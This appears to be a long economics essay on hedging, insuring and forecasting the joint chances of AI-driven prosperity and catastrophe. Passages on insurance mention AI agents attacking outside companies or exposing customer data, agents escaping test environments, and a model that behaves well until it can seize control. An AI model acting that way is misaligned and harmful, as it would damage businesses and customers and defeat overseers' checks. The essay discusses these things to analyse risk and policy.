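| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

The possibility of extinction weakens the hedge because shares pay nobody if everyone is dead. If a fifth of singularities end in extinction, AI shares lose almost a quarter of their price, while other shares lose only a tenth.

The household needs a hedge because it can't buy most of the AI capital that displaces it. Founders keep large stakes, private companies sell shares only to selected investors, and some of the companies that will profit most do not exist yet. If the household could invest in all of this capital, it would keep its share of total consumption and gain from the singularity like everyone else.

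People who can't hedge might prefer to stop AI. In one of the paper's examples, a singularity is more than twice as likely to raise the household's share of consumption as to lower it, yet the household would permanently give up 1 percent of its consumption to prevent AI development. With full access to AI capital, it would let development continue. The example assumes γ = 10, and even then the household would give up at most about 1.15 percent by the paper's formulas. With γ = 4, the value used for the share prices, the risk of displacement alone would not justify that sacrifice at these odds. The example also assigns zero utility to extinction and negative utility to every life, so it can't be used to judge how much the household should fear extinction.

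Government transfers could replace the missing hedge. The paper considers a larger singularity that multiplies total consumption by ten but halves the household's. A 30 percent tax on AI owners' consumption would leave the household with 3.5 times what it had before, even if the government wasted 27 percent of the revenue. In the smaller singularity, the same tax would leave the household with only slightly more than it had before. Transfers work better when the boom is larger because there is more to share. But this assumes that the government can still tax AI owners after a singularity.

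The evidence for this account of share prices is thin. The technology-heavy NASDAQ index has risen about 50 percent more than the S&P 500 since 2015, which is consistent with the paper's account but also with an expectation that AI companies would earn more. The paper's origin is another reason for caution. According to its appendix, which a human mostly wrote, early drafts contained a figure with fabricated data, and several automated checks still failed after the last corrections. However, the formula for ordinary shares does reproduce the prices in the table.

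### Donors who hold AI shares

Some donors practice mission hedging, which means investing so that they have more money when the problem they want to solve gets worse. A donor who funds AI safety might hold AI shares because they rise when AI advances quickly.

The correlation between prosperity and danger makes this more attractive for donors than for ordinary investors. If a donation removed one-thousandth of whatever risk exists, it would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points in the high-capability future, 20 times as much as the 0.001 points in the other. A person saving for their own consumption would value money only 1/44 as much in the high-capability future as in the other.

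A model that an investor and donor to effective altruism causes published in 2022 nevertheless usually found against mission hedging. It assumes that a donated dollar becomes more useful in proportion to AI progress. The yearly benefit of hedging is then roughly

correlation × volatility of the shares × volatility of AI progress,

where volatility is the standard deviation of yearly changes and the correlation is between the shares and AI progress.

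The donor gives up a better ordinary investment in return. The model compares a basket of AI-related shares, with an expected return of 7 percent and a volatility of 25 percent, to a mix of the world's shares and bonds, with 5 and 9 percent. If the donor borrows at 2 percent to raise the volatility of both to 30 percent, the expected returns become 8 percent for the AI shares and 12 percent for the mix. AI shares overlap less with what donors already own, which makes up for part of the difference. With γ = 2 and the model's other inputs, they still fall short by about 1.3 percentage points a year, so hedging is worthwhile only if

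correlation × 0.30 × volatility of AI progress > 0.013.

The correlation would have to exceed 0.43 at a volatility of 10 percent, 0.29 at 15 percent and 0.22 at 20 percent. Estimates of the volatility of AI progress ranged from about 4 to 20 percent, depending on whether they came from forecasts, benchmark scores or the revenues of other industries. Semiconductor shares had a correlation of only 0.17 with benchmark progress, barely more than the 0.15 for the S&P 500. The model's creator thought a carefully chosen basket would reach 0.5 at best.

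The assumption about the value of donations matters as much as these estimates, and the model's creator admits having no strong justification for it. In an alternative version, donors' wealth grows until transformative AI arrives, so fast progress leaves less time for growth. No reasonable inputs favored hedging in that version.

A donor who can't borrow could reply that the right comparison is between returns of 7 and 5 percent, which favors AI shares. One who thinks investors underestimate AI could buy the shares for profit alone. If AI companies grew from 5 percent of a stock index to 50 percent, they would outperform the index tenfold, and a donor who avoided them would miss nearly all of the gains. The estimates are also old. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) attributes roughly three-quarters of S&P 500 returns since ChatGPT's launch to the leading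 AI-related companies, so even a donor who just buys the index now holds a large bet on AI.

Mission hedging also depends on what late donations can buy. If AI advances quickly, there may be no time to train new safety researchers or build institutions, however much money donors have. But AI that can do research would let donors turn money into safety work much faster, provided the work is of the right kind and someone can check it. The shares would have to rise, and donors would have to sell them, while there was still time to influence how the most dangerous systems turned out. That would be possible if the boom lasted several years before the danger peaked, but not if it lasted only a few weeks.

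Many large donors to AI safety already have much of their wealth in AI companies, including Anthropic. A crash in AI shares could halve their funds while other investments were also falling. This would hurt less if the crash reflected slower AI progress, because safety work would be less urgent, but shares can crash while capabilities keep advancing. Critics also object that such investments give donors a financial reason to oppose restrictions on AI and might help the companies grow faster.

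### Betting on a crash

The economist Tyler Cowen has argued that people who worry about existential risk from AI should short the market, or bet that share prices will fall. Shorting would be a useful hedge against a disaster that ruined companies but left investors alive and exchanges open, as a major AI-driven cyberattack or a war over AI might.

Betting against shares would be a poor hedge against the futures that Jones describes. If the most dangerous AI also produces the largest boom, share prices would rise first, and short sellers would lose money for years before the catastrophe. Prices might keep rising while people lost control, for instance if AI systems ran most companies and traded with one another.

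Protection against a crash is also expensive to hold for long. Suppose someone sees a 10 percent chance of an AI-driven crash at some unknown time in the next 20 years, or about 0.5 percent a year. A one-year contract would have to pay 200 times its price to break even on average. An alternative is a fund that rises when markets become turbulent. But one such fund lost 90 percent of its value in about five years, and the Covid-19 crash only briefly restored it to its price of three and a half years earlier. Such a hedge could still be worthwhile for people who expect a crash soon, but those unsure of the date might do better to keep some cash or hold fewer shares.

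### Why pooling fails when everyone loses together

Insurance normally works by pooling separate losses. Suppose 10,000 households each have a 1 percent chance per year of losing $100,000 in a fire, and the fires are independent. The insurer expects 100 claims a year, for a total of $10 million. If it charges each household $1,300 a year, it can pay 130 claims, and the number of claims will exceed that less than once in 500 years.

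Now suppose each household still has a 1 percent chance of the same loss, but all the losses happen together. The average cost is again $10 million a year, but the insurer has no claims in 99 years out of 100 and owes $1 billion in the remaining year. Its $13 million in premiums would cover 1.3 percent of that.

| | Separate losses | One shared loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $10 million | $10 million |
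| Claims in a disastrous year | About $13 million | $1 billion |
| Premium that covers them reliably | About $1,300 | About $6,000 |

The insurer could promise full payment by keeping about $1 billion of investors' money in reserve. If the investors wanted an extra return of 5 percent a year for risking it, the reserve would cost $50 million a year, five times the average annual claims. More customers would not help, because each would add $100,000 to the losses in the same bad year.

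AI could cause losses that hit one business or many at once. A chatbot that promises a customer a refund causes a loss for one business. But Trout and Koyejo's group reports that three companies provide the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, so one faulty update could harm thousands of businesses at once. A court ruling that extended liability could also cause widespread losses, as could a feedback loop among AI agents from different companies, like the feedback loops among automated traders that cause sudden market crashes. Businesses can reduce the danger of widespread losses by keeping a second company's model ready as a backup, though that would not help against a weakness that all models shared.

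An AI disaster could also reduce insurers' ability to pay claims. Trout and colleagues point out that even an insurer with no AI customers would lose money on its investments if confidence in AI collapsed. The more the economy's prosperity depends on AI, the more insurers would lose in such a collapse.

### How insurers have responded to AI

Most insurance policies have no terms about AI, so they may cover AI-caused losses that insurers never priced. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was "silent" in this way in March 2026. The insurer Chubb also warns that one AI-driven event may trigger cyber, crime and several kinds of liability cover at once.

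American insurers have responded mainly with exclusions, clauses that remove a risk from a policy. The organization that writes much of the industry's standard wording introduced three for commercial liability policies, according to Jergler's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Another removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation, and the third applies to injuries and damage from a company's products or completed work. Insurers could use the exclusions from January 2026, and more insurers have been asking state regulators for permission to do so. A lawyer Jergler interviewed expects wide adoption, but said this would become clear only as customers renewed their policies.

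The standard definition of generative AI covers any trained system that can create content. It doesn't distinguish between a program that drafts a letter and an agent that can transfer money, although the agent could do far more damage.

AI agents create a further problem for cyber insurance, which typically covers break-ins by outsiders. Morgan Lewis' *When a cyber loss has no conventional hacker* (2026) gives the example of a company that lets an AI system into its network to repair security flaws. If the system exploits a flaw and exposes customer data, the policy may not cover the loss, because there was no hacker and the system had permission to enter. Insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley began reviewing their policy wording after AI developers disclosed that their agents had attacked outside companies, according to Carrier Management (2026).

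Some insurers have started to cover AI explicitly. In September 2026, Beazley added a clause that clarifies how its cyber policy treats AI-related attacks (Insurance Age, 2026, *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement*). CFC then added AI cover to its intellectual property policy (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*). Some British insurers are moving toward explicit cover, while American ones concentrate on exclusions (Law360, *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*). Munich Re and several startups sell separate AI liability policies with limits of $2 million to $50 million (PYMNTS, *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*).

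Exclusions and low coverage limits protect insurers from a shared loss but leave that loss with their customers. They may also slow the adoption of AI, since about 60 percent of business leaders in one survey said they had deliberately delayed it over concerns about errors. Slower adoption would reduce AI's benefits along with some of its dangers. John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October 2026 that broad exclusions would create confusion. He said there had been very few claims so far, and that the industry needed to understand better how AI risks add up (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). The small number of claims suggests that separate losses are uncommon, since frequent ones would already have shown up, but it is much weaker evidence about a shared loss that might happen once in 100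 years.

The terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, show what could follow if insurers discovered such a loss only when it happened. Insurers withdrew terrorism cover after the attacks, which grounded airlines and halted construction projects whose loans required it, until the government stepped in. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the deaths and property damage cost $56 billion in today's money, out of a total economic loss of about $150 billion. Consumer fear probably caused most of the rest, but the withdrawal of cover also contributed.

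### Making developers pay before a catastrophe

Compulsory insurance could make developers more careful even if it never fully compensated anyone. In the earlier alignment tax example, a company whose unsafe design was worth 100 would accept a tax of at most 5 percent to avoid a 5 percent chance of disaster, because bankruptcy limited its loss to 100. If the law required the company to insure against 1,000 of the damage, a fair premium would be 50, and the company would accept a tax of up to 55 percent.

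Insurance encourages a company to choose the safer design only if the insurer can tell the designs apart and charges less for the safer one. Otherwise both designs cost the same to insure, and the company has less reason to be careful because the insurer pays for part of the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm on balance when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. He thinks this is most likely for catastrophes that harm bystanders. Market forces do little to protect bystanders because they aren't customers who can take their business elsewhere.

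Trout therefore recommends a narrow insurance requirement that covers catastrophes and leaves routine losses to the market. Ideally, the major developers would buy this cover from a mutual, an insurer they owned jointly, so that each had a financial reason to check that the others were careful. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because the risk would stay within the company. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance and therefore has an interest in such rules, although he says it did not fund this study.

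A mutual insurer owned by AI developers could also offer weak protection if its members all wanted lenient standards. They compete to release stronger models, and an AI disaster might bankrupt several of them at once. Mutual insurance has worked for American nuclear power, but a nuclear plant does not gain customers by operating more recklessly than others.

Liability for near misses would make companies pay before a catastrophe that could make payment impossible. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes that when a company causes a small accident that could have become a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages that reflect the catastrophe it risked. Suppose careless development causes 100 small accidents for every catastrophe, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If the company paid an extra $10 billion for each small accident, its expected payments would match the expected harm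 from a catastrophe, and nobody would have to collect $1 trillion afterward.

The ratio is hard to know. If there were actually 10,000 small accidents per catastrophe, the right penalty would be $100 million. Courts would have to choose between such figures without ever having observed the catastrophe. The proposal would also give companies a strong reason to hide near misses, so it would need rules that require companies to report them. Other scholars want to limit punitive damages, because insurers can more easily cover a liability whose size they can predict.

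### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for insuring a valuable technology with a small chance of enormous damage. American electric companies refused to build nuclear plants until insurance limited their possible losses. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which Trout and colleagues describe as a system of three layers:

- Private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million of damage from an accident.
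- The nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion.
- The government takes responsibility for the rest.

A limit on their share of the loss gave private insurers the confidence to enter the market. They hired engineers to inspect the nuclear plants, and by the 1970s they were judging the risk of incidents remarkably well despite very little data. So far the government has earned slightly more from the system than it has paid out. Its backstop for terrorism insurance, by contrast, is a plain subsidy, and there is some evidence that it has made policyholders less careful.

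A similar system for AI could let governments demand security and transparency in exchange for covering the largest losses. Governments could also share summary results from classified tests of what models can do, which would help insurers set prices.

The layers would have to be much larger for AI, however. The private and industry layers for nuclear power would cover about 14 percent of a $100 billion disaster. They would cover less than 0.2 percent of the direct health losses from the Covid-19 pandemic in the United States, which exceeded $10 trillion. AI models are also harder to inspect. An inspector can learn much of what matters about a reactor that will run for decades in the same place, but AI models change within months, and inspectors can't yet reliably tell whether a model has a hidden goal.

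The precedent also shows how insurance can raise prosperity and danger together. The cap on losses made nuclear power possible, which brought both electricity and accidents. A public backstop for AI would likewise encourage companies to use AI more, so its effect on total risk would depend on whether its conditions improved safety enough to offset the extra use.

### Losses too large to compensate

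Catastrophe bonds could provide some money beyond what insurers have. Investors in these bonds receive a high rate of interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. A trust holds the money from the start, so the payer can't go bankrupt. The bonds are expensive and make up only about 0.5 percent of cyber insurance. Investors would also have to judge the risk of an AI disaster with far less information than AI developers have.

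The table gives a rough idea of who could pay for AI losses of different sizes, based mostly on the judgments of Trout and colleagues.

| Direct loss | Who could pay |
|---|---|
| Up to $50 million for one customer | Insurers that sold separate AI policies in 2026 |
| Up to the low tens of billions | Private insurers, with difficulty |
| Hundreds of billions or more | Mostly governments |
| Human extinction | Nobody |

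Compensation moves money from people who have escaped a loss to people who have suffered it. As a loss spreads, fewer people can pay and more need the money. In an extinction, nobody is left to pay or be paid, so a contract covering it would be worthless, however large the promised payout. Money can help against extinction only if people spend it beforehand to make extinction less likely.

Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure against extinction, but suggest that insuring related smaller risks may help control the risk of extinction. This is plausible where the same safeguards prevent both. For example, an insurer that covered developers for cyberattacks by escaped agents would want them to isolate their test environments, which would also make it harder for a more dangerous system to escape. Insurance would do little against a model that behaved well in ordinary use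 and waited for an opportunity to seize control. Such a model would produce few claims, so the insurer might even charge its developer less.

Insurers covering smaller losses have often made new technologies safer. In 1894 they founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment, and its certificates became a condition for getting insurance long before laws referred to them. Insurers could ask for similar tests of AI agents, pool their incident records and charge careful customers less. They would have to update their prices much faster than usual, because past claims provide little information about a model released last month.

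Insurance can make each use of AI safer and still increase total harm, because businesses that can insure AI will use it more. Under the earlier formula, expected harm would rise by half if insurance reduced the rate of misbehavior by a quarter but doubled the number of opportunities for it. For routine errors this may be worthwhile, since the extra use also brings benefits and the insurer compensates the victims.

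## Forecasting benefits and harms together

Insurers, donors and governments need to know how likely an AI boom and an AI catastrophe are to occur in the same future, but forecasters usually estimate the two separately. Economists forecast growth and other people forecast extinction, often for different dates and with different assumptions about how capable AI will become.

In the example with two futures, the chance of both high capability and a catastrophe is 8 percent, while multiplying their separate probabilities gives 3.4 percent. Those separate probabilities, 40 percent for high capability and 8.6 percent for catastrophe, are consistent with any chance of both from zero to 8.6 percent. If it were zero, highly capable AI would carry no risk of catastrophe and less capable AI would carry a 14 percent risk. If it were 8.6 percent, all the risk would come from highly capable AI, which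 would have a 21.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A government would want to hurry toward highly capable AI in the first case and might want to hold it back in the second, but making either forecast more accurate would not reveal which case was true.

Growiec and Prettner similarly write that scenarios in their tree with the same p(doom) are not equivalent, because they lead to different growth and welfare.

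### Growth forecasts at three levels of AI

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) solved half of this problem by asking people to forecast the American economy at different levels of AI capability. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organizations, 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. The survey took eight hours on average. Only about 3 percent of the experts they contacted completed it, so they reweighted the economists' answers to match the experience and location of everyone they had invited.

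Their three scenarios describe what AI can do in 2030, whether or not people use it:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that could handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it could handle almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can shorten years of research to months or days.

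Participants gave each scenario a probability and forecast growth within it. They also gave an unconditional forecast, which reflects all their beliefs about AI and the economy. The typical unconditional forecast for the years up to 2030 was growth of 2.5 percent a year, compared with about 2 percent in government and private forecasts. The table shows the median forecasts for 2045–2049.

| Group | Unconditional growth | Growth after rapid AI progress | Range after rapid progress (10th to 90th percentile) |
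|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |

Karger and colleagues summarize the experts' forecast as economic growth of about 4 percent by 2050 if AI progresses rapidly. The unconditional forecasts reflect little of this faster growth because economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of only 14 percent. If we treat the economists' medians as averages, growth in the other two scenarios must average about 2.3 percent. Rapid progress would then add more than a percentage point to growth, but the possibility of it raises the unconditional forecast by less than 0.2 points.

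Karger and colleagues decomposed the variance in experts' long-run economic forecasts and found that most of it came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than from different expectations about AI progress. This fits Coey's view that economists and AI optimists disagree mostly about bottlenecks. Two people who agree completely about how capable AI will be, and how dangerous, can therefore see very different correlations between prosperity and danger. Someone who expects rapid progress to raise growth by one point will see a much smaller covariance than someone who expects it to raise growth by ten.

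The study by Karger and colleagues covers forecasts of AI progress, growth, the labor market, inequality and the effects of policies, but it does not measure the danger of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reports that some economists mentioned existential risk in their written explanations as one reason growth might be extreme.

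This makes it unclear whether the growth forecasts describe potential or realized prosperity. Including a small chance of extinction hardly changes a forecaster's median but can greatly lower the 10th percentile. An economist who saw more than a 10 percent chance of extinction after rapid progress, and included it, could not have given a 10th percentile of 1 percent growth. At least half of the economists gave that figure or a higher one, so they either thought the risk was no higher than 10 percent or left it out. Asking about the chance of a catastrophe in each scenario would have resolved the ambiguity and produced a joint forecast.

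### Surveys that ask about both extremes

Surveys of AI researchers have asked about very good and very bad outcomes in a single question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) describes the largest of these surveys, which dates from October 2023 and is now mainly of historical interest. The survey asked researchers to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. About 2,700 of them divided 100 percent probability among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good", such as rapid growth in human flourishing, to "extremely bad", such as extinction.

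Sixty-eight percent of the researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48 percent of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. Among the pessimists, 59 percent gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5 percent chance. The median researcher gave the extremely good outcome 10 percent and the extremely bad one 5 percent. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll, found that the American public was also divided in its expectations, with optimism about AI's scientific advances and worry about jobs.

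The researchers' answers show that a person can be both hopeful and fearful about AI, but not whether potential prosperity and danger are correlated. The five outcomes are mutually exclusive, so a researcher who gives 10 percent to each extreme gives no probability to both happening. This makes the two extremes negatively correlated by construction, as realized prosperity and catastrophe usually are. The question also assumes that highly capable AI exists, which removes the main source of the correlation that Jones describes. To find that correlation, the survey would have to include the same question about a future without such AI. If respondents then gave almost no probability to either extreme, capability would be a common cause of both.

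Grace and colleagues also asked about extinction directly, using three wordings for different groups of researchers. Forty-seven percent gave AI more than a 10 percent chance of causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. When the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control AI, 51 percent did, even though this narrower event can't be more likely. The difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that wording affects the answers at least as much as the finer distinctions researchers might want to draw.

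The estimates depend far more on who answers. The table compares several groups. Grace and colleagues report the first three estimates, which come from the Forecasting Research Institute's work on extinction risk in 2022. Growiec and Prettner report the Metaculus figure, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the figure for a Harvard audience.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Typical answer |
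|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts | The same | 3% |
| Experts on existential risk in general | The same | 4.75% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | 5%, of which AI accounts for about 3 points |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment, slightly different wording | About 50% |

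The Harvard audience chose to attend and answered more than two years after the researchers did, so its estimate doesn't indicate what experts think. But these differences show how risky it is to combine one group's growth forecast with another's extinction probability. An analyst could pair the economists' 3.5 percent growth forecast with a risk of 0.38 percent or 50 percent, but neither risk was estimated for the rapid scenario in which economists expected that growth.

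### Disagreement between people and uncertainty within one person

Even if the same people answered survey questions about both growth and danger, analysts could misread the results. People who predict more growth might also predict more danger, but this correlation across forecasters can differ from the correlation across the futures that any one forecaster considers possible.

Suppose two forecasters expect potential consumption of 1.5 if AI capability is low and 10 if it is high, and think that only highly capable AI is dangerous, but disagree about everything else.

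| Forecaster | Chance of high capability | Risk if capability is high | Average potential consumption | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.8 | 5% | 8.3 | 4% |
| Pessimist | 0.4 | 40% | 4.9 | 16% |

Suppose two forecasters both think danger exists only in the rich future, but the one who expects more prosperity expects less danger. Prosperity and danger are then negatively correlated across the two forecasters, even though each believes they are positively correlated across futures. Conversely, if one forecaster is certain of high capability and another is certain of low capability, the first will predict more of both prosperity and danger, but neither will see any correlation across futures.

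Someone who trusts the optimist and the pessimist equally should account for the correlation within each forecast and the correlation between the two forecasts. Averaging their joint probabilities gives a covariance of 0.34, which is the average covariance within the forecasts (0.44) minus 0.10 for the disagreement between them.

This distinction applies to a remark by Grace and colleagues that many researchers who gave high probabilities to bad outcomes also gave high probabilities to good ones. This may be because some people expect AI to matter enormously and others expect it to change little. But the pattern describes differences between people, and could arise even if each researcher saw no connection between benefit and danger. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)? (2025)* illustrates how large these differences can be by contrasting Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the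 chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 percent, with Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero.

### When capability forecasts are too low

If growth and danger both depend on capability, forecasters who underestimate capability will underestimate both. Suppose the true probability of high capability in the example with two futures is 0.6 instead of 0.4. Average potential consumption is then 6.6 instead of 4.9, and the overall risk is 12.4 percent instead of 8.6 percent. An analyst who sees that AI is improving faster than expected but corrects only the growth forecast will still have a risk estimate based on the old view of capability.

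Forecasters have recently made this kind of mistake about capability. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, by a little. Todd's own forecast, which was more ambitious than most, was that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 94 percent by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion at the end of the year, but the companies had $100 billion by July.

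The largest error concerned new mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers took part in a successor to the 2023 survey, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Todd reports that their median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these prize problems in September 2026. As late as that summer, top human and AI forecasters had put the chance of AI solving one within the year at 5 percent, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026).

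These misses are probably correlated. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether a recent speed-up in AI progress would last, and that his forecasts often assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, which made many forecasts wrong at once. The record is therefore good evidence that forecasters misjudged one trend, but weaker evidence that they will always underestimate the pace of AI progress.

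Todd's comparison covers capability, adoption and revenue, so it can't show whether estimates of catastrophe were too low. Someone can predict benchmark scores well and still be wrong about what capable systems will do. The comparison does show that an error about capability need not cause an equal error about growth, since most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

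The forecasts by Karger's economists could be wrong in the same uneven way. If the probability of rapid progress is 28 percent instead of 14, their unconditional growth forecast should rise only from 2.5 to about 2.7 percent. But if a catastrophe is possible only after rapid progress, its probability should double. Underestimating AI progress may therefore make a growth forecast slightly too low and the accompanying estimate of danger much too low.

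### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction

Forecasters improve by finding out how wrong they were, and nobody will find out that they gave extinction too low a probability. Scoring rules usually reward honesty. Under the logarithmic rule, for example, a forecaster who gives an event a probability p receives

ln p if it happens, and ln(1 − p) if it does not.

Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who reports a probability p of extinction scores ln p if it happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 10 percent gets the best average score by reporting 10 percent. But nobody would survive an extinction to receive the score ln p. The only score a forecaster can receive is ln(1 − p), which is highest when p is zero. A forecaster who cares about reputation should therefore report zero risk, whatever they believe.

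Prediction markets have a similar flaw. A contract that pays a dollar if humanity goes extinct is worthless to its holder, so its price should be close to zero however great the danger. A contract that pays a dollar if humanity survives until 2100 doesn't isolate the danger either. It should cost the same as a safe bond that pays a dollar on the same date, because both pay if humanity survives and are worthless if it doesn't. At a real interest rate of 3 percent, that is about 11 cents. The price is low because buyers must wait decades for the dollar, not because they see an 89 percent chance of extinction. Any information about extinction would be in the interest rate, where it is mixed with expectations of growth.

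Forecasting platforms that use points instead of money still have a scoring problem, because nobody would be left to collect points for correctly predicting extinction. Forecasters therefore score best by giving it a probability near zero. Metaculus users nevertheless give it 5 percent, so many of them evidently don't report the answer that would score best. Nobody knows how much this incentive lowers the average. The average may also be biased upward, since people who worry about extinction have more reason to answer questions about it, and they can give a high answer that might influence policy without losing money.

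Forecasters could be scored on events less severe than extinction, such as the number of AI agents that escape from test environments in a year or the damage from AI-enabled cyberattacks. This would show who understands the early stages of the danger, but it would help less with a system that behaved well until it could take control. Feedback can therefore improve the growth estimate in a joint forecast but mostly can't improve the extinction estimate, so a good record on growth is not a reason to trust the same forecaster on extinction.

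### Building a joint forecast

A forecaster can still avoid the independence assumption by estimating capability first. The procedure has four steps:

1. Define a few levels of AI capability and give each a probability.
2. For each level, estimate growth on the assumption that no catastrophe occurs.
3. For each level, estimate the chance of a catastrophe.
4. Combine the estimates, then check whether growth and danger are still related within each level.

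Without the assumption in the second step, the growth figures would already include some of the danger, as they may for some of Karger's economists. The table gives an example with invented numbers.

| AI progress | Probability | Yearly growth without a catastrophe | Chance of catastrophe | Probability of this level with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.4 | 2% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Moderate | 0.4 | 3% | 3% | 1.2% |
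| Rapid | 0.2 | 6% | 15% | 3.0% |
| Average or total | 1.0 | 3.2% | 4.6% | 4.6% |

The forecaster should compare the totals with direct answers to the same questions. If someone who gave these estimates had earlier put the overall chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, one of the answers must be wrong. Karger and colleagues checked participants' growth forecasts this way and asked them to reconsider any that were inconsistent.

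In the example, the probability of both rapid progress and a catastrophe is 3 percent. Multiplying their separate probabilities would give 0.9 percent. The covariance identity shows how much the correlation changes any expected value the forecaster wants to calculate.

To check whether growth and danger are still correlated once capability is known, the forecaster can imagine learning that progress was rapid, and then ask whether also learning that growth was unusually high would change the estimate of danger. Suppose it would, because rapid progress is equally likely to be managed well or badly. Good management brings 8 percent growth and a 5 percent risk, while bad management brings 4 percent growth and a 25 percent risk. The averages for rapid progress are still 6 percent growth and a 15 percent risk, so the table does not change. But the overall covariance between growth and danger falls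 by about half, because the better-managed futures are both richer and safer. The forecaster should then split the rapid row into one row for good management and one for bad.

Economists can fill in the columns on growth and safety researchers the columns on how AI systems might fail, since each group knows more about its own subject, but both must have the same kind of AI in mind. In 2023, AI researchers gave even odds that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, and even odds that machines could do every occupation by 2116. These two descriptions are nearly equivalent, yet the dates differ by almost 70 years. If economists and safety researchers interpret "rapid progress" differently, the combined table will not describe any possible future.

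### Scenarios, question trees and simulations

Other methods can also represent benefit and harm together. The easiest to understand is a set of scenarios, such as those Korinek and his co-workers wrote for Anthropic. Its main weakness is that writers often give the scenarios no probabilities, so nobody can calculate an average or a correlation. If the writers include one future with fast growth and great danger and another with neither, readers may conclude that prosperity and danger are correlated, when the writers only chose to combine them that way. Adding a scenario that breaks the pattern, such as dangerous AI with slow growth, makes that choice visible.

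A tree of conditional questions can represent many more combinations. Growiec and Prettner's tree needs only four probabilities, but the number of branches doubles with every yes-or-no question. Alexander thinks it would be crazy to ask people to forecast the 1,024 branches that ten questions produce. AI forecasters could do it cheaply, and they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. But about a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, and the experts he spoke to believed it was still behind the best human forecasters on these. Small errors along a branch also multiply, so the probability of a rare combination, such as abundance followed by catastrophe, is often the least accurate number in the tree.

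Conditional forecasts can also mislead someone choosing a policy. Suppose AI is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, or fairly safe, with a 1 percent risk. A pause in development would halve either risk. Governments notice some of the danger, so they pause in 80 percent of the dangerous futures and 10 percent of the safe ones. The chance of catastrophe is then 8.9 percent if governments pause and 4.5 percent if they don't. Both forecasts are correct, but a reader could easily conclude that pausing doubles the risk. Alexander notes that forecasters can reduce this problem by adding questions to the tree about whatever influences the decision, such as the warning signs that governments saw in this example. They need to know what those influences are to do this. The Forecasting Research Institute is using the strategy game *Freeciv* to measure how well AI forecasters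 separate cause from correlation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

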